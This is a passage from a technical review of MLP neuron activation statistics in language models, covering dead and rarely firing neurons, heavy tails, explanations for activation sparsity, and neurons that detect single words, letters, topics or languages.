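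Their samples were also narrow. They used collections of labelled texts, such as film reviews and news stories, and calculated the statistics separately for each label. A coordinate that responds only to computer code would rarely have responded to these texts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average excess kurtosis ranged from 0.16 to 0.99 across five collections, and the average skewness was close to 0.

They also tested how many coordinates were "practically normal". A coordinate passed if, at every cutoff, the share of its values below the cutoff was within 10 percentage points of a Gaussian's. About 91 percent of coordinates passed on one collection, and more than 99.8 percent on the other four. This test allows very heavy tails. The noisy neuron from the previous section that responds at ten standard deviations on one token in 100 has an excess kurtosis of 23.5, but it would pass because its largest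 gap is about 9.5 points.

The average kurtosis is a stricter check. With an average excess kurtosis of 0.99, only about 4 percent of coordinates could have an excess of 23.5 if the rest were exactly Gaussian. Heavy tails therefore seem uncommon among the coordinates of Llama-3.2-3B on these texts, but this result can't support or contradict a claim about the model's MLP neurons.

### Dead neurons in OPT

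The strongest evidence for dormancy comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Because OPT uses ReLU, a neuron can be counted as inactive when its activation is exactly zero. To look for dead neurons, they ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, computer code, Reddit posts, legal documents and biomedical abstracts.

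In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons never activated. Larger models generally had more of these dead neurons, and their other neurons activated less often. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also activated least often, and many of them respond only to particular words or short phrases.

The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, though, so they can't be a majority in any of these models. Even if 70 percent of the neurons in every layer of that half were dead, they would make up only 35 percent of the whole model.

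The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues point out that it normalises each vector after the attention and MLP steps, while the other OPT models do so before them. This is a plausible cause, but one exception can't establish it, because the OPT models weren't designed as a controlled comparison. The exception does show that a ReLU language model need not have dead neurons.

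A neuron counted as "dead" never activated on this sample, but it may activate on other text. If tokens were independent, zero activations in 20 million tokens would put a neuron's true firing rate below about one in 6.7 million, with 95 percent confidence. But tokens come grouped in documents, so this bound may be too low. For example, a neuron that responds only to chess notation would look dead in any sample without chess games. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

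A count of dead neurons can also be too low, because a neuron can count as alive even if it activates only at the start of a text. Voita and colleagues found some neurons that activate only at the first few positions of a passage. They also excluded the first token of each text from their search for word detectors, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.

These results don't show how many neurons in OPT have heavy-tailed activation distributions, because the study recorded only whether each neuron was active. That is enough to calculate firing rates, but not skewness or kurtosis.

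### How the threshold and the text change the answer

The OPT criterion doesn't work for GELU or Swish, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold. That choice can affect the measured firing rate more than any difference between neurons. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), one neuron in layer 11 of GPT-2 small fires on 70.9 percent of tokens if firing means an absolute activation above 0.1, but on only 11.3 percent if it means an activation above 1. The neuron's activation distribution has a large hump near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. A threshold of 1 separates the two humps, while a threshold of 0.1 counts much of the large hump as firing.

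A threshold on the absolute value has a further quirk with GELU, because of the small dip in the function below zero. Pre-activations between about −1.5 and −0.25 give activations below −0.1, so they also count as firing. Consider a neuron whose pre-activations are Gaussian with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Criterion for firing | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Absolute activation above 0.1 | 59% |
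| Activation above 0 | 16% |
| Activation above 1 | 1.6% |

The same neuron is usually active by the first criterion and mostly dormant by the last. Its pre-activation does not have a heavy tail.

The choice of text can matter just as much. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares neurons' gate values, measured after Swish but before multiplication by the linear value, on Wikipedia text in seven languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method identified 188 neurons whose values on English differ sharply from those on the other six languages. These neurons averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the rest, and 70 percent of them had a negative average on English. Many of them would look dormant in an English sample but active in a multilingual one.

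The same study warns against treating low values as absent. Setting these neurons' gates to zero on English text raised the model's prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, by only 0.011. Replacing the gate values with their average on the other languages raised it by 1.47. The study concludes that the neurons carry information about English in their negative values. A simpler reading is that the gates are already near zero on English, so setting them to zero changes little, while the other replacement activates the neurons on text where they are normally inactive. Under either reading, the model depends on these neurons staying low on English text, and a count of activations above zero would miss most of that role.

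### What is known about gated models

The same study comes closest to measuring firing rates in current models. It recorded how often the gate value was positive in each layer, using 50,000 tokens from each of the seven languages. The average was 24.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 28.9 percent in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model. On average, gates in these models were therefore below zero about three-quarters of the time.

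This supports a weak version of the claim. Because neurons had a positive gate on an average of 24.7 percent of tokens, at least half of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B must have a gate at or below zero on half or more of the tokens in this sample. In the quietest layer, where the average was 16.3 percent, the same is true of at least two-thirds of the neurons.

We can't tell from a layer average whether most neurons fire rarely. The average would be 24.7 percent if every neuron had a positive gate on about a quarter of tokens, but also if about three-quarters of neurons almost never had a positive gate and the rest almost always did. A gate slightly below zero also lets a small activation through, so a neuron with a negative gate isn't necessarily silent.

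The pattern by depth differs from OPT's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of positive gates falls from 38 percent in the first layer to about 16 percent in the middle of the network, then climbs to 48 percent in the last. SmolLM3-3B also has its highest shares at the two ends, but the share varies less regularly in between. The concentration of dead neurons in OPT's first half therefore does not seem to be a general rule for transformers. The comparison is loose, though, because having a negative gate is a much weaker condition than being dead.

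In every layer of both models, the share of positive values among the products of the gate value and the linear value is within 0.2 percentage points of 50 percent. This share doesn't measure how often the neurons are active. The linear value is positive about as often as negative, so even a neuron with large activations on only one token in a million could be positive on half of all tokens.

Heavy tails are probably common at this point of measurement because gating can produce them even in neurons that aren't specialized for narrow contexts. The simplified gated neuron in the previous section has Gaussian inputs and detects nothing in particular, yet its activations have an excess kurtosis of about 40 when its gate is positive on 24.7 percent of tokens. Almost every neuron in a gated layer could therefore have leptokurtic activations even if both of its pre-activations, the weighted sums,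 were perfectly Gaussian.

Published examples don't show how common mostly dormant neurons are. The histogram that Shabalin and Piotrowski print for Gemma 3 4B has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides, but it covers only one neuron.

For most of their experiments, Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only the strongest activations in a layer, typically about 50 on each token. This fixes the average firing rate. If a layer has 10,240 neurons and each counts as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, the average unit is active on about 0.24 percent of tokens, however the activations are distributed. That rate follows from the cutoff, so it isn't evidence that the neurons were dormant before the researchers applied it.

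*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) covers Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. For each neuron, the researchers rescaled the weighted sums of its inputs and calculated their Wasserstein distance from a standard Gaussian, which is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. This gives a measure for individual neurons in modern gated models, but it doesn't isolate heavy tails, since a lopsided or two-humped distribution can also score high. A strong response on one token in 100,000 would hardly affect the distance, because so few values would have to move.

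*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports statistics such as the mean, standard deviation, extremes and quantiles of gate values before the nonlinear function, measured over 5,000 texts. These statistics pool all the neurons in a layer, so they don't show how any one neuron behaves over time.

A search found no neuron-by-neuron census of firing rates or kurtosis in recent Llama, Qwen or Gemma models. The table lists the figures for MLP neurons, with a dash where there is no count.

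| Model and point of measurement | Dead | Rarely firing | Heavy-tailed | Near-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium, pre-activation | – | Universal neurons fire less than others; no count | Typical of the universal 1.27%; others not counted | Most of the others |
| GPT2-small, pre-activation | – | As above | Typical of the universal 4.16%; others not counted | Most of the others |
| Pythia-160M, pre-activation | – | As above | Typical of the universal 1.26%; others not counted | Most of the others |
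| OPT-66b, activation | Over 70% in some early layers; none in the second half | Most common in the layers with many dead neurons; no count | – | – |
| OPT-350m, activation | None | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gate | – | Gate positive on 24.7% of tokens on average; no count | – | – |
| SmolLM3-3B, gate | – | Gate positive on 28.9% of tokens on average; no count | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, activation | – | – | One published example | – |

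## Why does training produce neurons that rarely fire?

Before training, a ReLU neuron with random weights has a positive activation on about half of all tokens. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2022) reports that training reduces this share to an average of 2.7 percent in T5-Base, a Google language model. The training objective did not penalize activity, so the drop must be a side effect of ordinary training.

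Researchers have proposed several explanations. More than one can be right, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Why neurons fall silent | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Most words and topics are rare, so their detectors seldom have anything to respond to | Neurons should stay active if the training data have no rare features |
| Noise rejection | A detector needs a high threshold to ignore everything except its feature | Detectors of rarer features should have higher thresholds |
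| Optimisation | Gradient descent itself favours inactive neurons | Neurons should fall silent on any data, even random data |
| Interference | Features with overlapping directions set off each other's detectors | Specialisation should depend on how many features compete for how many neurons |

### Rare features and background noise

If a word makes up one token in 10,000, a neuron that detects only that word is inactive on the other 9,999. A neuron that detects only a topic such as chess or contract law also fires rarely, because few documents cover that topic. The data explanation therefore explains very low firing rates if training produces neurons that each detect one rare thing, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such neurons.

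A neuron that detects a rare feature must also avoid firing on noise, which has far more chances to trigger it than the feature does. In the earlier example of a noisy neuron, the feature adds 10 to the weighted input on 0.1 percent of tokens, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The feature almost always exceeds the thresholds below, so the thresholds differ mainly in how often noise also exceeds them.

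| Threshold | False firings per true firing | Tokens on which the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.23% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.10% |

False firings at a threshold of 2 are mostly weak, because noise seldom exceeds 2 by much. Even so, a ReLU neuron's false firings would produce slightly more total output than its true ones.

A bias of −4 sets a threshold of 4. A detector for a common feature can manage with less: if the feature occurred on 10 percent of tokens, a threshold of 2 would give only 0.2 false firings per true one. More generally, if the feature adds a to the input and occurs with probability p, a token is as likely as not to contain it when the weighted input equals

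t = a/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/a

For a = 5, this is 2.9 for a feature on one token in 10, 3.9 for one in 1,000 and 4.8 for one in 100,000. Rarer features need more negative biases, but the bias changes only logarithmically with rarity.

Gradient descent may not find a good detector even when one exists. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, trained a small ReLU network on nearly the same problem. Each input had 200 coordinates of Gaussian noise, one of which also carried a signal of +3 or −3, and the network had to output the signal's sign. All its neurons shared one bias, which started at zero. With a low learning rate (the size of each training step), the bias barely moved. Above a critical rate of about 0.0006, the bias became clearly negative and test accuracy improved.

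Their analysis of a simplified version of the network explains the jump. The network can reduce its early errors by balancing the output weights of the neurons for positive and negative signals so that their noise cancels, or by lowering the bias so that noise no longer gets through. Small training steps balance the output weights first, which leaves almost no gradient to move the bias. Large steps overshoot the balance, so the output weights swing back and forth, and the gradient pushes the bias down on swings in both directions. Whether a network learns threshold neurons can therefore depend on the step size as well as the data.

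Adding noise during training has a similar effect. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) compared image classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units, trained with and without noise on their activations. Noise increased both lifetime and population sparseness. Dropout, which randomly switches units off, gave the sparsest first layer, and Gaussian noise gave the sparsest second layer.

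### Silence on random data

Li and colleagues provide the most direct test of the data explanation. They first checked that the low average in T5 did not come from a few frequently active neurons and many dead ones. In the first encoder layer, they counted how often each of the 3,072 neurons fired over 409,600 tokens. About 93.5 percent of neurons fired on less than 10 percent of tokens, and 99 percent fired on more than 1 percent, so at least 92.5 percent had firing rates between 1 and 10 percent. None were dead, and the least active fired roughly four times, on about 0.001 percent of tokens. The other layers looked similar.

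This is strong evidence that most neurons in a ReLU language model can be inactive on most tokens. But a neuron that fires on 5 percent of tokens isn't necessarily responding to a narrow context.

To find the cause, they turned to ViT, a transformer that classifies images, and changed what it had to learn. Normally trained, its base version had positive values among 6.3 percent of activations. They then trained it on three kinds of altered data:

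| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Real images, with 50, 70 or 100 percent of labels random | Activity fell as label noise rose to 70 percent; at 100 percent, early layers were sparser and later ones denser; every layer stayed below 10 percent |
| Images of random pixels | The first four layers were sparser and the last few denser; every layer stayed below 10 percent |
| Random images with random labels, none ever repeated | The first four layers were sparser; middle layers rose to roughly 10 to 20 percent |

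The third experiment never repeated an image, so the network had nothing to memorise. When the set of random images is fixed, a network can memorise them, which in effect makes each image a rare feature that some neurons could detect. Without repeats, the middle layers were more active, so memorisation may account for part of the inactivity, but their activity remained far below the initial 50 percent.

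These results rule out the strong form of the data explanation, in which neurons rarely fire only because natural data contain rare features. A weaker form is still plausible, because the data clearly affected how active each layer was. The results may not apply unchanged to language models, since the controls used images. The controls also measured only the share of positive activations, and a network trained on noise could have a similar average to one trained on text even if their individual neurons behaved very differently.

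Li and colleagues also offer a reason why training would silence neurons on any data. Take a network whose last step multiplies each activation a_i by a vector of output weights v_i and adds up the results. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for an active neuron's pre-activation is the dot product of v_i with the current error, f(x) − y. At the start of training, the output weights are random, with an average of zero, and unrelated to one another or to the correct answer y. All the terms in the dot product then average out to zero except the one that pairs the neuron with itself:

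expected gradient = a_i × (average squared length of v_i)

This is positive for every active neuron, so gradient descent lowers the neuron's pre-activation. An active neuron adds a random vector to the output, and that vector is as likely to point away from the right answer as towards it. On average it only adds error, so weakening the neuron reduces that error. ReLU passes no gradient through neurons that are already off, so training on the same token does not switch them back on. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

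The proof covers only the start of training, because after the first update the output weights are no longer independent of the labels. But it is consistent with T5's training, where the share of positive activations fell early and stayed low, and with the finding that moderate label noise makes neurons in ViT fire less. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) also found that noisy labels produce sparse activation patterns, in experiments ranging from a single neuron to a standard image classifier.

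Larger T5 models had sparser activations. In many middle layers of a 32-layer version, fewer than 1 percent of activations were positive. Wider layers had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller percentage of the layer. The extra neurons could be detectors for rarer features, as the data explanation suggests, or they could just be more neurons for gradient descent to switch off.

### Do flat minima favour inactive neurons?

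Many later theories of why neurons stay mostly inactive through the rest of training start from the idea that gradient descent tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Training estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise tends to push the weights out of sharper minima. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on a token, a small change to its input weights doesn't affect the loss on that token. Solutions with many inactive neurons should therefore tend to be flatter.

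*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) applies a version of this argument to individual neurons, conjecturing that the noise in training shrinks each neuron's combined activation across the training set. A neuron that is active on only a few examples has a small total, so the noise should favour such neurons. This would produce lifetime sparseness, but the conjecture remains unproven for general networks.

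*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extended the argument to deep networks, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turned it into an equation for ReLU layers:

average number of active neurons = augmented flatness / average of ‖x‖²(∂ℓ/∂a)² over active neurons

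"Augmented flatness" is a sum of curvature measures, and lower values mean a flatter solution. It equals the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input weights. Each active neuron contributes ‖x‖²(∂ℓ/∂a)² to the squared gradient, where ‖x‖ is the length of the layer's input vector and ∂ℓ/∂a is the effect of the neuron's activation on the loss. Inactive neurons contribute nothing, so dividing the total by the average contribution of an active neuron gives the number of active neurons. In a transformer, the calculation treats each token as if it had its own copy of the weights.

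The equation therefore holds for both sparse and dense networks. It can't show by itself that flatness causes sparsity, which depends on how the numerator and denominator of the ratio change during training. Peng and colleagues measured both while training a ReLU version of ViT on two image collections. The numerator, augmented flatness, increased, which means that the solution became less flat by this measure. The denominator increased faster, so the number of active neurons fell. Growing flatness did not cause that drop in these runs, although a preference for flat solutions may have kept the numerator from rising further. Activity rose slowly again late in training on the larger collection.

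When a ReLU neuron is off, its activation is zero and its function is flat, so small changes in the input have no effect. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues separated these two properties with artificial activation functions that output +1.6 or −1.6 on their flat stretch instead of zero. Pre-activations should gather where the output is zero if training favours small activations, or on the flat stretch if it favours insensitivity to small input changes. In most layers at least 70 percent of activations were nonzero, and in the deeper layers at least 70 percent of pre-activations ended up on the flat stretch.

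Training apparently favours the flat part of the activation function, even when the output there is large. This counts against explanations in which gradient descent simply drives activations towards zero, including a literal reading of Li and colleagues' argument. However, the experiment used functions with abrupt edges and an extra network component, both designed to strengthen the effect. GELU and Swish are flattest at inputs far below zero, where their output is also small, so both accounts lead to similar predictions for ordinary language models.

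Peng and colleagues also changed the architecture to lower the ratio. They added separate bias vectors for different tokens, kept layer inputs from shrinking and used a new activation function. For both images and web text, these changes made activations on test data at least 36 percent sparser in relative terms.

### Interference between features

In a real network, much of the "noise" in a neuron's input comes from other features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a network that had to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.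 At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. A feature with a value of 1 therefore adds about 0.31 to the detectors for its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 on each detector removes this false signal unless both of that detector's neighbours are present at once. Two or more of the five features occur together on 81 percent of inputs if each is present half of the time, but on only 8 percent if each is present a tenth of the time. Rare features can therefore share dimensions with little interference, and a negative bias removes most of what remains.

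Features also have to share neurons when a network has too few to give each feature its own. By this argument, rare features should make neurons less specialised, but Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found a different pattern in a network with more neurons than features. They randomly projected 512 features into 64 dimensions and trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. Each feature was present on one input in 64, so about eight were present at a time. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its summed responses to all features.

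Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. At low rates, the network relied mostly on neurons that responded to a large share of the features. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. As in Ahn and colleagues' task, the learning rate determined which solution training found, but here both solutions performed equally well. A network can therefore reach a low loss without specialised neurons, even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

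Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the biases at about −1 and let them drift slowly upwards until neurons began to fire. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. The method was less reliable when the network had to compute the absolute values of the features instead of just recovering them.

Wider layers also had more monosemantic neurons. The negative starting bias slightly worsened the loss in layers with 256 to 512 neurons, but improved it once there were more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that networks develop polysemantic neurons because they have too few neurons. Researchers dispute how far this applies to real language models, where nobody knows the number of features.

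The number of monosemantic neurons fell once features appeared on more than about one input in 32. Almost none were left at one in four, when about 128 features shared 64 dimensions on a typical input. Rarity can help neurons specialise because it makes individual features easier to separate, but it can also hinder specialisation because it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

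As features became rarer in these networks, the threshold rose relative to the interference, in line with the noise-rejection argument. The apparent conflict with the Gaussian example comes from the threshold's absolute value, which fell. Monosemantic neurons began to respond when their feature's value reached about 0.4 if features were present on one input in 64, but at about 0.3 if they were present on one in 256. The interference fell faster because all the features became rarer together. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so the interference should have a standard deviation of about 0.2 in the first case, with eight features present, and about 0.1 in the second, with two. The threshold therefore rose from roughly two standard deviations to three.

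### Neurons that specialise in one part of the data

In these studies, the task required the networks to detect features. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) examined whether neurons specialise when the network isn't told which context an input comes from. The inputs came from separate clusters, each with its own predictive direction, and the correct output depended only on an input's position along its cluster's direction. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on inputs and correct outputs, without cluster labels.

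The researchers scored neurons in two ways. For a neuron with input weights w and a cluster with mean μ and predictive direction v, both of length 1, the specialisation score is

S = √((w·μ)² + (w·v)²) / ‖w‖

A score of 1 means the weights respond only to the cluster's mean and predictive direction. A neuron counts as specialised if its highest score over all clusters is at least 0.9. For a gated neuron, both sets of input weights must score at least 0.9 for the same cluster.

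The monosemanticity score, M, uses activations instead of weights. It is the neuron's average squared activation on its own cluster, divided by the sum of its average squared activations on each cluster. With 25 clusters, a neuron that is equally active on all of them scores 0.04, and one that responds only to its own cluster scores 1.

The researchers applied the scores to the "active" neurons, those with large enough weights to matter to the output. For 25 clusters, they found:

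| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, of active | Average M of specialised | M above 0.5, of specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 45.7% |
| ReGLU (gated, with ReLU) | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 71.8% |

When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neurons reached the specialisation threshold, so the alignment did not arise by chance. But specialised weights don't guarantee a specialised response, since more than half of the specialised GELU neurons got most of their activation from other clusters. Multiplying the last two percentages for each function gives the share of active neurons that met both criteria, which was only about 10 percent for ReLU and 42 percent for ReGLU.

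The pattern held in a harder version with 50 clusters whose directions overlapped. Over 99 percent of specialised ReLU and ReGLU neurons in that version had a monosemanticity score M above 0.5, compared with 69 percent for SwiGLU, the function common in current language models. A higher M didn't always mean better predictions. With 25 clusters, SwiGLU had a lower M than ReGLU but less than half its test error.

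Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that the weights of a ReLU network specialise early in training if they start very small. The network's output is close to zero at first, so the neurons hardly affect each other. Each neuron turns towards a direction in which its response correlates strongly with the correct output. Directions that mix several clusters are unstable, so almost every neuron ends up aligned with a single cluster, which depends on its random initial weights. About 200 neurons would be enough to cover all 25 clusters with 99 percent probability. The proof covers only this alignment and does not show that neurons become monosemantic.

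Specialisation also has a practical advantage. In a related setting, the researchers show that an MLP can learn the task from a number of examples that grows as a power of the number of clusters, while methods that use one set of features for all inputs cannot. This result gives a reason for training to build neurons for particular contexts, which the data explanation lacked. However, the evidence comes from shallow networks and artificial clusters, and text does not divide into clusters as neatly.

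### Inactivity without a heavy tail

A negative bias makes a neuron fire less often, but it cannot give the neuron's pre-activations a heavy tail, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change kurtosis. Noise rejection therefore explains why a neuron that detects a rare feature has a negative bias, but the heavy tail must come from the feature itself.

The optimisation accounts explain why neurons are mostly inactive, but not why their activation distributions are leptokurtic. In Li and colleagues' argument, the downward push is proportional to the activation, so it weakens strong responses most, which does not explain why a few extreme ones survive. The flat-minima equation counts the neurons above zero but does not constrain the shape of their distributions. A neuron with Gaussian pre-activations would also fire 1 to 10 percent of the time, the rate Li and colleagues found for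 most neurons in T5, if its mean pre-activation were 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations below zero.

A neuron's pre-activations have a heavy tail only if its input weights pick out something that is both rare and strong compared with the rest of its input. The data explanation can account for this, but specialisation alone may not be enough. In the 25-cluster task, inputs vary just as much along one cluster's predictive direction in every other cluster as they do in that one. Suppose a specialised neuron weights its cluster's mean three times as heavily as the predictive direction, and its bias cancels the mean. If we ignore the small remaining noise, its monosemanticity score after ReLU would be 0.99, but its excess kurtosis would be only 1.3 before ReLU, compared with about 143 after.

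Interference between features makes a neuron's input less heavy-tailed. If the input is the sum of n independent features with equal weight, its excess kurtosis is that of a single feature divided by n. A feature that is on for one token in a thousand has an excess kurtosis of 995, but the sum of a thousand such features has an excess kurtosis of about 1. Heavy tails should therefore be most common among neurons whose input weights select one or a few rare features.

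This fits GPT-2, where universal neurons have both strongly negative biases and heavy-tailed pre-activations, while most other neurons look Gaussian. The universal neurons seem to detect rare, strong features, with thresholds high enough to exclude weaker inputs. The optimisation accounts could explain any inactivity in the other neurons without rare features. Comparing the pre-activations of the same network trained on real data and on random data would test this directly. If neurons rarely fired in both cases but developed heavy tails only with real data, inactivity and heavy tails would have different causes.

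## In which contexts do rarely active neurons fire?

The context that makes a rarely active neuron fire strongly can be as narrow as a single word or as broad as a field of medicine. The most detailed surveys of neuron responses were published in 2023 and 2024 and cover older models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 revise some of their findings, mainly about how deep in the model some kinds of neurons are found.

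### Single words

The simplest narrow context is a single token. Voita and colleagues searched the first half of each OPT model for neurons that respond to particular tokens whatever comes before them. They ran more than 5 million tokens of text through the models and called a neuron a token detector if it met three conditions:

- Between one and five tokens account for at least 95 percent of its activations.
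- It activates at least 95 percent of the times that one of these tokens appears.
- The tokens that meet the second condition together account for at least 95 percent of its activations.

The second condition rules out neurons that respond to the word only in a particular context, and the other two rule out neurons that also respond to many other things. OPT-66b has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 percent of its 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word. For example, one responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter or a preceding space, and another responds to "he", "him" and "himself".

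Different layers detect different tokens. No layer of OPT-66b has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover more than 10,000. The output weights of the "weather" neuron raise the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" as the next word and lower the score of "weather" itself. More than 80 percent of token detectors similarly push the residual stream away from the token that triggered them. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons help remove the current word from the residual stream, which has to represent the next word by the last layer.

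Larger OPT models also have more neurons that specialise in phrases of two or three tokens.

### Letters, commas and medical abstracts

In their study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families. Each test labels every token "yes" or "no", for example according to whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains:

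score = 1 − [(1 − β) × variance on "no" tokens + β × variance on "yes" tokens] / total variance

Here β is the share of "yes" tokens. The score is 1 for a label that explains all the variance in the neuron's activation and 0 for an irrelevant label. A label that marks every response correctly can still score low if the context is rare. For example, the earlier noisy neuron responds at ten standard deviations on one token in 1,000. Such a label would score only 0.09 for this neuron, because the responses account for only that share of the variance. If the neuron rests well below zero, GELU suppresses much of the noise, which would raise the score.

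The largest family consists of unigram neurons, which fire on one word or part of a word, much like OPT's token detectors. Alphabet neurons, a variant, respond most strongly to a single letter standing alone and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Universal alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 English letters.

Another neuron fires when the previous token contains a comma. Gurnee and colleagues found more neurons of this type by shifting each label one token along and rerunning the tests. The comma neuron can fire on almost any token, so a list of the tokens that activate it most would look random to a researcher who didn't check the preceding tokens. An earlier attention step must have moved the information about the comma to the current token.

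Other neurons respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 grammar neurons among the 458,752 in a 32-layer model. Disabling these neurons changed the part of speech of the predicted next word 41.2 percent of the time on average. The experiment tested neurons in groups, so it doesn't show that any one of them detects a single grammatical feature, or that they fire rarely.

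The last family responds to topics. One neuron activates in medical abstracts but not in non-medical text, and others respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Topics are harder to label automatically than letters or commas. Gurnee and colleagues labeled them using each text's source within the Pile and the output of a statistical topic model. They acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons unclassified.

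Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7 percent a quarter of the way through training to 5.7 percent at three-quarters, and more than 80 percent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. These results support the claim that universal neurons are a stable product of training, but Nandan and colleagues did not retest what the neurons respond to.

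### Sparse probing and the French neuron

A researcher can also start with a property of the text and look for neurons that track it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for more than 100 properties, such as the language of a passage or the occupation of a person it names. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their tool was the probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the property is present if the sum exceeds a threshold. A k-sparse probe gives nonzero weights to at most k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 uses one neuron and a cutoff. The procedure has three steps:

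1. Record a layer's activations on text with and without the property.
2. Choose k neurons. One layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons, which allow about 5 × 10²⁶ groups of eight, so the researchers mostly ranked neurons individually. The simplest ranking uses the difference between a neuron's average activation with the property and without it.
3. Fit the weights and threshold, then test the probe on new text.

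They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To find a neuron for French, researchers averaged each neuron's activation over passages of up to 512 tokens from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. They then tested whether a probe using a single neuron could separate French from the other eight languages. A neuron that responds only to French nouns could also pass this test, since its average would be higher in French, so they checked the activations token by token and found that the neuron they had identified responds to French text in general.

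They then ablated a French neuron by setting its activation to zero on every token. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8 percent and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French passages by only 0.2 percent. The largest model has 524,288 neurons, compared with 12,288 in the smallest, so its representation of French may be spread across more neurons. The French neuron also fires on French names and other tokens associated with France in text that isn't French.

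Averaged over all models and properties, with the best layer chosen for each, single neurons did nearly as well as small groups:

| Neurons in probe | F1, ranked by difference in averages | F1, near-exhaustive search | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The score for eight random neurons suggests that information about many of these properties is also spread widely across a layer, so a high score for one neuron doesn't prove that the network stores the property only in that neuron.

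A high F1 score also doesn't prove that a neuron's context is narrow, because the test text usually contains far more examples of the property than ordinary text does. Suppose a neuron fires on 95 percent of title tokens and 1 percent of other tokens. If a quarter of the test tokens come from titles, its F1 score is 0.96. In text where one token in 1,000 comes from a title, only 9 percent of its activations are on titles. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example in scientific papers, a neuron that scored above 0.95 for paper titles even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings.

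Two-word phrases, unlike languages, were picked out by small groups of neurons rather than by single neurons. The researchers found single neurons in the early layers that almost perfectly separated "social security" from "social" or "security" in other pairs, but on a wider range of text these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they checked. Phrases can share neurons in this way with little confusion because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token.

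### One token or a whole document

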